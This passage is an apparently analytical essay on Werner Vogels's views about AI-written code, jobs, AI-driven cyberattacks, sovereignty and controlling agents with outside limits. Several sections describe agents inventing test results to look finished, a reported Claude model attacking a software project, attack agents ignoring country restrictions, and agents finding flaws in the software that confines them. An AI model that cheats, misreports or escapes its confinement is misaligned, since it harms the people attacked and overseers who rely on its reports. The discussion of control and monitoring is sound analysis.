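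This is a sound rule for companies. A bank that could blame its software would have little reason to check it, and customers would have nobody to hold to account. The rule's meaning for an individual engineer is less clear. Regulators usually deal with the company, and managers usually decide how much code a team must release and how many people will review it. An engineer who has to approve 2,000 lines in a morning can be blamed for a mistake they had no fair chance to find.

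In Vogels's story, the customer service agent could take responsibility for the tables once she had a button that stopped the sale. The story suggests that an engineer who answers for AI-written code also needs the power to stop a release, and enough time to judge when to use it. Vogels asks for mechanisms, but he puts most of the duty on developers and says much less about what their employers owe them. His rule also suits a company that sells coding tools, because it leaves the customer responsible for bad code.

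### Plausible is not the same as true

Vogels has a technical reason for not letting engineers blame the machine. In a July 2026 talk, he said that large language models are optimised for plausibility rather than truth and cannot verify their own output, so the systems around them must check it. CEOInterviews.AI summarises the talk in its profile, *Werner Vogels*. He made a similar argument in a 2026 Polish interview in Spider's Web, *"AI nie zna prawdy"* ("AI does not know the truth").

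The distinction matters a great deal in programming, where a program with one wrong character can look almost identical to a correct one. A model that has learned what code usually looks like can therefore produce convincing code that doesn't work. But Vogels's description is too simple for the coding agents of 2026. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and agents catch many of their own mistakes by running their programs, reading the error messages and trying again. Error messages don't show, however, whether the program does what the customer meant.

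For stronger assurance, Vogels turns again to automated reasoning, which uses mathematical proofs. He told the keynote audience that Kiro can combine it with a specification to produce verified code. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the possible inputs, a proof can cover all of them.

Consider a program that moves an amount *a* from an account holding *x* to an account holding *y*. The bank wants to be sure that the program never creates or destroys money. Afterwards the accounts hold *x* − *a* and *y* + *a*, and

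(*x* − *a*) + (*y* + *a*) = *x* + *y*.

The total stays the same for every possible amount, which no number of tests could establish. But the equation also holds when *a* is −100, where the "sender" gains 100 and the other person loses it. A program the bank has proved correct could therefore let customers take each other's money. The equation also holds when *a* is larger than *x*, so a customer could send money they do not have. The bank needs to require that *a* is greater than zero and no larger than *x*.

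If its assumptions about the rest of the system are right, a proof guarantees that a program meets the stated requirements. It cannot show that the requirements are complete. Automated reasoning is a strong answer to the problem of plausible code and greatly reduces how much code people need to read. They still have to decide what the program should do, and a vague goal such as "treat applicants fairly" is hard to turn into something a machine can prove.

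### Can people keep up?

Amazon now builds software so fast that reviewing it line by line looks unrealistic. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Velocity Labs, a team at AWS, took only a few days to turn an idea for an open-source AI model into something anyone could download. People outside engineering teams now write code too. Beth Galetti, who runs Amazon's human resources, wrote 100,000 lines, according to PPC Land, presumably with a lot of help from AI. At 500 lines a day, one reviewer would need 200 working days to understand them.

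If Vogels means that a person must understand every line, many companies probably already can't follow his rule. A more workable version would have people agree on the requirements and examine the riskiest changes, such as those that affect payments or medical records, while tests, proofs and other AI systems check the rest. Vogels seems to be moving this way, since the headline of the Polish interview summarizes his position as "a machine must guard the machine". Someone would still have to sort the risky changes from the safe ones, and a mistake there could let dangerous code through without anyone reading it.

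Companies can also make the problem worse by rewarding volume. Osmonbekov wrote that Amazon employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial internal leaderboard of AI use, which Amazon shut down in May 2026. Kirorank was also a mechanism, and it was very effective at changing people's behaviour, but it measured AI use rather than useful work.

Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers that October. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the company used Vogels's phrase to declare "the era of the Renaissance Developer". Terkowitz, a senior engineer at Amazon, told colleagues that the company should judge them by long-term results for customers. He called measures such as the amount of AI they use "deeply flawed", and warned that people who treat these measures as targets will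 drive up costs and make software more complicated. He added that finding AI unhelpful for one's work is not a failing.

The guideline supports Vogels's view that the result matters more than the tool, but the accompanying memo urges engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible or risk being left behind. Terkowitz also defended the flawed measures as a rough guide, because they still correlate well with useful output, and encouraged managers to compare the heaviest and lightest AI users on their teams. An engineer who reads that may reasonably decide it is safer to use more AI.

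### Are junior engineers in trouble?

Vogels was less careful about jobs in 2026 than in the keynote. In July he dismissed anxiety about junior engineers as mostly noise, in Nolan's paraphrase. In September he told the interview programme On the Record that it was "a media story more than anything else" and that there was "absolutely no evidence that jobs are disappearing", according to excerpts in *Werner Vogels*. He expects people to move from paperwork to jobs that need judgement, insight and creativity.

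By the time he said this, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had studied American payroll records and reported in 2025 that employment had fallen by 13%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, but it is evidence about the people Vogels was asked about. He hopes that workers will move into jobs that need judgement, but this does little for 22-year-olds who have not yet had the chance to develop it.

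Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 three months later, its largest corporate reductions ever, according to PPC Land. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, denied that the first round was related to AI, as Rogelberg reported in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI is 'one of the dumbest ideas'*. Some of the cuts had other causes, such as Amazon's retreat from big-budget video games. But according to People Matters, Jassy has also said repeatedly that generative AI will reduce Amazon's corporate headcount over time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole worry is a media story.

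Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, gives the best reply on Vogels's side. CRN's *AWS CEO Says AI Not 'Taking Away Jobs'* reports that Amazon was on track to hire more than 11,000 interns and early-career software engineers in 2026, and that Garman said it was hiring as many developers as ever. He called replacing junior staff with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard", The Stack reported. He argued that juniors cost the least and tend to be the keenest users of AI tools, and asked who will have learned anything in ten years' time if companies stop hiring them.

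That is a strong argument for hiring juniors, and it fits Vogels's point that people learn the craft from one another. It is weaker as a forecast of what companies will do, because any one company can save money by letting others train beginners and then hiring them once they are experienced, even if the whole industry suffers. The figure of 11,000 also combines permanent staff with interns, who may leave after a few months. Amazon could support Vogels's claim much better by publishing how many permanent junior engineers it employs each year and how many of its interns get jobs.

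## Which AI dangers does he stress, and which does he play down?

Vogels worries most about misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. He says much less about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. He calls himself a techno-optimist but says he also sees "the dark side", which he traced in his predictions for 2027 to two human causes, bad actors and an unpredictable geopolitical landscape. In September 2026 he described technology as neutral and named security and guardrails as his main concerns, according to the profile *Werner Vogels*.

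### Software that attacks itself

Vogels's main example of misuse predates generative AI. In 2017 the WannaCry program spread around the world, locking the files on each computer it reached and demanding a ransom. It used an attack method stolen from the US National Security Agency. Vogels stresses that a software patch had been available for 59 days, so every victim could have been safe.

It used to take experts weeks to find a security flaw and turn it into an attack, so attackers had to choose their targets carefully and defenders had time to patch. Vogels thinks this has changed, because AI agents supply the expertise and an attacker can afford to run hundreds of them at once. He points to a single agent run that found a 27-year-old flaw for less than $50, as Gibson noted. That price leaves out the runs that find nothing, but even a few hundred of those would cost much less than a team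 of experts.

Patches can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old version of a program with the new one can see where the fault was. An AI agent can do this quickly, leaving everyone who hasn't installed the patch exposed.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack of this kind from the end of August. One person used a few hundred agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws made public four days earlier. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the campaign eventually reached 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model with downloadable weights. Seven weeks later, attackers were trying out two flaws in PHP, a language most websites use, 12 hours before a fix existed. The venture capital firm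 Andreessen Horowitz published this account, and technology investors have reasons to make a new problem sound big. The cases still support Vogels well, because when no patch exists, the only complete defence is to find the flaw before attackers do.

He predicts that in 2027 organisations will do this with agents of their own, which will attack a new program hundreds or thousands of times before its release and keep attacking it for as long as it runs. Defenders have an advantage because they can read their own code and start before anyone else has seen the program.

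Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, shares Vogels's concern. After attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws on Amazon's decoy servers, Moses wrote that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or a published warning into a working attack, as Ezra and Zhang report. Moses and Vogels both work for Amazon, so their accounts are not independent.

WannaCry is an awkward example for the remedy Vogels proposes, because a patch already existed and the victims only needed to install it. Agents that attack a running system could show its owner that an old flaw is still unpatched, but a school with one part-time technician may not get round to patching it.

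Repairs could also become the bottleneck. If agents find 300 real flaws in a week and a team can safely fix 40, the team is left with 260 known ways into its product. Vellante similarly argues that the security value depends on proven findings, accurate repairs and the ability to recover. Large software companies will probably work as Vogels describes by the end of 2027, but the practice almost certainly won't extend to "every system", the phrase he uses in his heading.

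Amazon sells a defence against these attacks. In June 2026 AWS launched Continuum, a service that finds flaws in customers' code, checks which ones matter and helps to fix them, according to *AWS Unveils A New AI‑Powered Vulnerability Management Platform* (Poireault, 2026). Amazon cited Continuum as an early sign that the prediction was coming true. On December 1 AWS extended it to cover open-source software with hidden malicious code, attacks in progress and agents that a company does not know it is running, according to *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* (Boero, 2026). Vogels was therefore predicting demand for something his employer had already built. The attacks are real, but a customer should ask whether installing updates promptly would do more good for less money.

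### Sovereignty, cost and culture

Technology chiefs used to ask Vogels mainly how to control their costs. Over the past year, they have first asked how international tensions might affect where they keep data and which services they depend on. He calls this concern sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data and systems. AI makes the concern more urgent because an agent can copy a database to another country, or swap one AI model for another, in minutes. Each time a system changes, he wants it to produce proof of where the data is, who holds the encryption keys and which model has access to the data.

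Vogels told Geronimo (2025), in *Amazon's Werner Vogels on how cloud, data, and culture are shaping AI*, that AWS customers control their own encryption keys and that there are "no backdoors". Holding the keys can stop a cloud company from reading stored data, but not from switching off the service. A European hospital that fears a US government order to cut off its service needs a backup that somebody else runs. Vellante adds that customers should know who controls the system when it switches to a backup, since a backup abroad could end their sovereignty in the emergency they were preparing for.

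Vogels warns that isolation is not the same as control. A ministry that keeps everything on its own badly maintained servers may well be easier to hack. But an American cloud company has an obvious reason to discourage foreign governments from leaving, so his advice needs checking case by case.

He worries about cost because agents make it unpredictable. A person who asks a chatbot a question gets one answer, but an agent may take five steps or five hundred to finish a job, and the customer pays for all of them. This is another reason he advises against paying for the biggest model when a smaller one will do. He also told TMTPost that cost is a good rough measure of sustainability, because a smaller bill usually means a customer has used fewer resources. This works when one company chooses between two models, but not for the world as a whole if cheaper AI leads people to use far more of it.

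He also worries about models that can produce a language but do not reflect its culture. He told TMTPost that a model trained on Dutch history and writing would be very blunt, as people say the Dutch are. He also said Chinese users would not trust an assistant that did not show respect the way they expect. He praised a Saudi model trained entirely on Saudi text.

Vogels passes over a danger specific to local training. He told Geronimo that people in different cultures talk about some topics more or less than others. Sometimes this is a matter of manners, but sometimes people avoid a topic because they could be arrested for discussing it. A model trained on what people are allowed to publish will learn the censor's preferences along with the local customs, and its users may still find it polite and trustworthy.

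### Who answers for an agent?

Vogels gave his fullest account of his view of agents in Shenzhen in October 2026. According to TMTPost, he said that people created AI and that it has no independent will, so people are responsible for whatever an agent does. He said that whoever builds an agent must be able to control it, and is at fault if they set no limits and the agent runs uncontrolled and keeps learning by itself.

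He wants a separate program to check each action against written rules before the agent takes it, and to refuse anything the rules do not allow. Builders should not rely on the agent's good behaviour. The agent should also work in a closed environment. For example, an agent that books travel could book hotels below a set price but could not open the staff's email. Where lives or regulated services are at stake, he wants a person to approve what the agent does.

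Moral and legal responsibility for an agent, however, does not make the agent predictable. A dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone, even if it has never bitten anyone before. That rule gives owners a good reason to use a lead, but it doesn't help them predict whether the dog will bite. AI's lack of a will of its own doesn't make it much more predictable either. A chess program has no will in any ordinary sense, yet it makes moves its programmers could not have foreseen.

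Vogels acknowledged in the interview that some agents had recently done things their developers did not expect. Such behaviour can matter even when it is rare. Suppose an agent cheats on one task in a hundred, for instance by inventing a test result to make its work look finished. It has about a 90% chance of completing ten tasks without cheating, so a developer who tries it a few times will probably see nothing wrong. At a thousand tasks a day, it would cheat about ten times.

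The builder also isn't always the one who caused the problem. A company that builds an agent usually gets the underlying model from another company. If that model tends to cheat, the builder had no part in the training that caused it. The builder can choose a better model, but only if someone has tested the available models and published the results. Vogels puts the responsibility on the builder, who is often an AWS customer. Model developers should carry a good share of it too, including Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns.

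Misalignment has already occurred outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during a test that July, without causing harm. Ezra and Zhang write that the agents used by the criminal behind the print-server campaign also disobeyed, ignoring instructions to avoid a list of 28 countries.

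### How far outside limits can go

That list was only an instruction. If a separate program had blocked every connection to those 28 countries, it would not have mattered whether the agents obeyed. The main strength of Vogels's approach is that such limits work even if the builder does not understand an agent's motives. An agent with no access to the payments system cannot steal from it, whatever it is trying to do. Since nobody can yet read a model's motives reliably, it makes sense to start with limits of this kind.

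In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI system's motives from controlling the options open to it. Vogels works almost entirely on the options. Carlsmith's essay is about the situations that remain, where an AI system could successfully do something harmful and its motives determine whether it does.

Useful agents are often in such situations. Suppose a company lets an agent write to customers about their refunds. A rule can limit the size of each refund and the number of emails, but it can't detect a polite message that misleads a customer about their rights. Catching that requires a program that can interpret the message, and such a program probably needs its own AI model. Amazon has released a small model that gives an agent a yes or no on whether to take an action, with a confidence score. Its answer could be a useful second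 opinion, but it can also be wrong.

The builder must also foresee where the agent will work. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers normally begin by deciding which parts of the world belong to their system and in what conditions it will run. A lift stays in its shaft, so its designers can list most of what might go wrong. That is harder for an agent that can browse the internet and write new programs. Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, doubts that their methods carry over to advanced AI, because anyone who tries to apply them soon runs into unsolved scientific questions.

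Vogels's own warning about cyberattacks raises another problem. An agent that can cheaply find a flaw experts missed for 27 years might also find one in the software that confines it. He could answer that the builder's agents should attack that software first and report what they find. That would help a lot with an agent that cheats occasionally, but less if the testing agents were copies of the confined one, since they could miss the same flaws or fail to report them for the same reasons.

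Outside limits are therefore a good defence against today's agents, which mostly misbehave clumsily, and every company that uses agents should have them. These limits become less reliable as agents get better at finding flaws and as people give them wider powers. They also don't protect against people who choose not to install them, such as the attacker in August.

### Superintelligence, pauses and regulation

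Other people in the industry were discussing larger dangers by the autumn of 2026. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training after a wave of misalignment incidents. She added that some researchers and industry leaders now considered the risk of humanity losing control of AI urgent enough to slow AI development. Amazon's spokesperson said that companies should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

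None of Vogels's five predictions for 2027 is about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), human extinction or a pause in development. TMTPost does not report him discussing these topics in Shenzhen either, a month after Amazon's statement. He may well have addressed them elsewhere, since he often speaks in public. Leaving a danger out of a talk also does not mean he denies it, particularly as his audience mostly wants to know what to build next year.

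His remark that AI has no will of its own comes closest to a denial. But in the same interview he warned about agents that run loose when nobody has limited them, so he evidently thinks people could lose control of an AI system. He more likely meant that people cannot blame a machine than that a machine cannot act against its makers' wishes. According to Capital Brief's *How AWS hopes to shape the future of hallucination machines*, he had likewise described technologists at re:Invent in 2025 as shaping the human consequences of automation rather than being its passengers. Somebody who holds that view can still think the consequences might be terrible.

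He also seems drawn to the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that consciousness probably depends on living matter. If Seth is right, AI on silicon chips may never be conscious. That would matter a great deal for how people should treat AI systems, but it would be little reassurance about safety, because the agents did not need to be conscious to break into 395 organisations.

When Vogels told TMTPost that fear is a very bad way to make decisions, he was talking about companies that rush to adopt AI because they are afraid of missing out, not about people who fear AI itself. Customers see three new models a week, he said, and some charge ahead with their eyes closed. He advises them to stop, learn what the technology can do and ask their own developers, because only knowledge removes fear.

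Vogels's advice to his customers to understand a system before using it is good advice for a bank choosing a chatbot, but it would be more demanding for the AI laboratories. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A laboratory that followed Vogels's advice might have to wait quite a while, so the advice could support the slowdown that Amazon declined to call for. He has not drawn that conclusion in these interviews. He worries more about people failing to do good with AI, and said in July 2026 that the ethical question is why they are not using it on hard human problems.

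When he discusses regulation, he mostly talks about existing rules, such as those for banks and hospitals. In his 2026 interviews, he neither calls for nor opposes new laws on advanced AI.

Matt Garman of AWS has joined the safety debate more directly. In a blog post on November 23, 2026, he argued that drivers rely on ordinary brakes and steering to stay safe and keep the emergency brake as a last resort. He wanted developers to build AI in the same way, "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside", according to Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*. This is close to what Vogels said in Shenzhen. As a rule of thumb, Garman added, an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Giving it fewer is wiser, because an agent can misuse the same permissions thousands of times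 within hours.

The comparison with cars is a good argument for ordinary engineering but a poor one against emergency brakes, because carmakers use both and make sure the emergency brake works before anyone needs it. Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that Garman also warned that "hype" about AI safety can distract leaders from building better software, and urged companies to be bold in using AI. Eight days after the blog post, Garman unveiled spending caps for AI and Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within limits a company writes (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). Amazon can sell a customer protection from an agent that breaks its limits or a surprise bill, but it has no comparable product for the loss of human control over AI.

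According to Bensinger, Garman conceded that acting responsibly might include halting production of new models, even while others release theirs without proper tests. That goes further than anything Vogels said in Shenzhen. But a company that stops alone may lose its customers to competitors, so a halt would probably need an agreement between companies or a law, and Vogels's rule that builders answer for their own agents offers no way to reach either.
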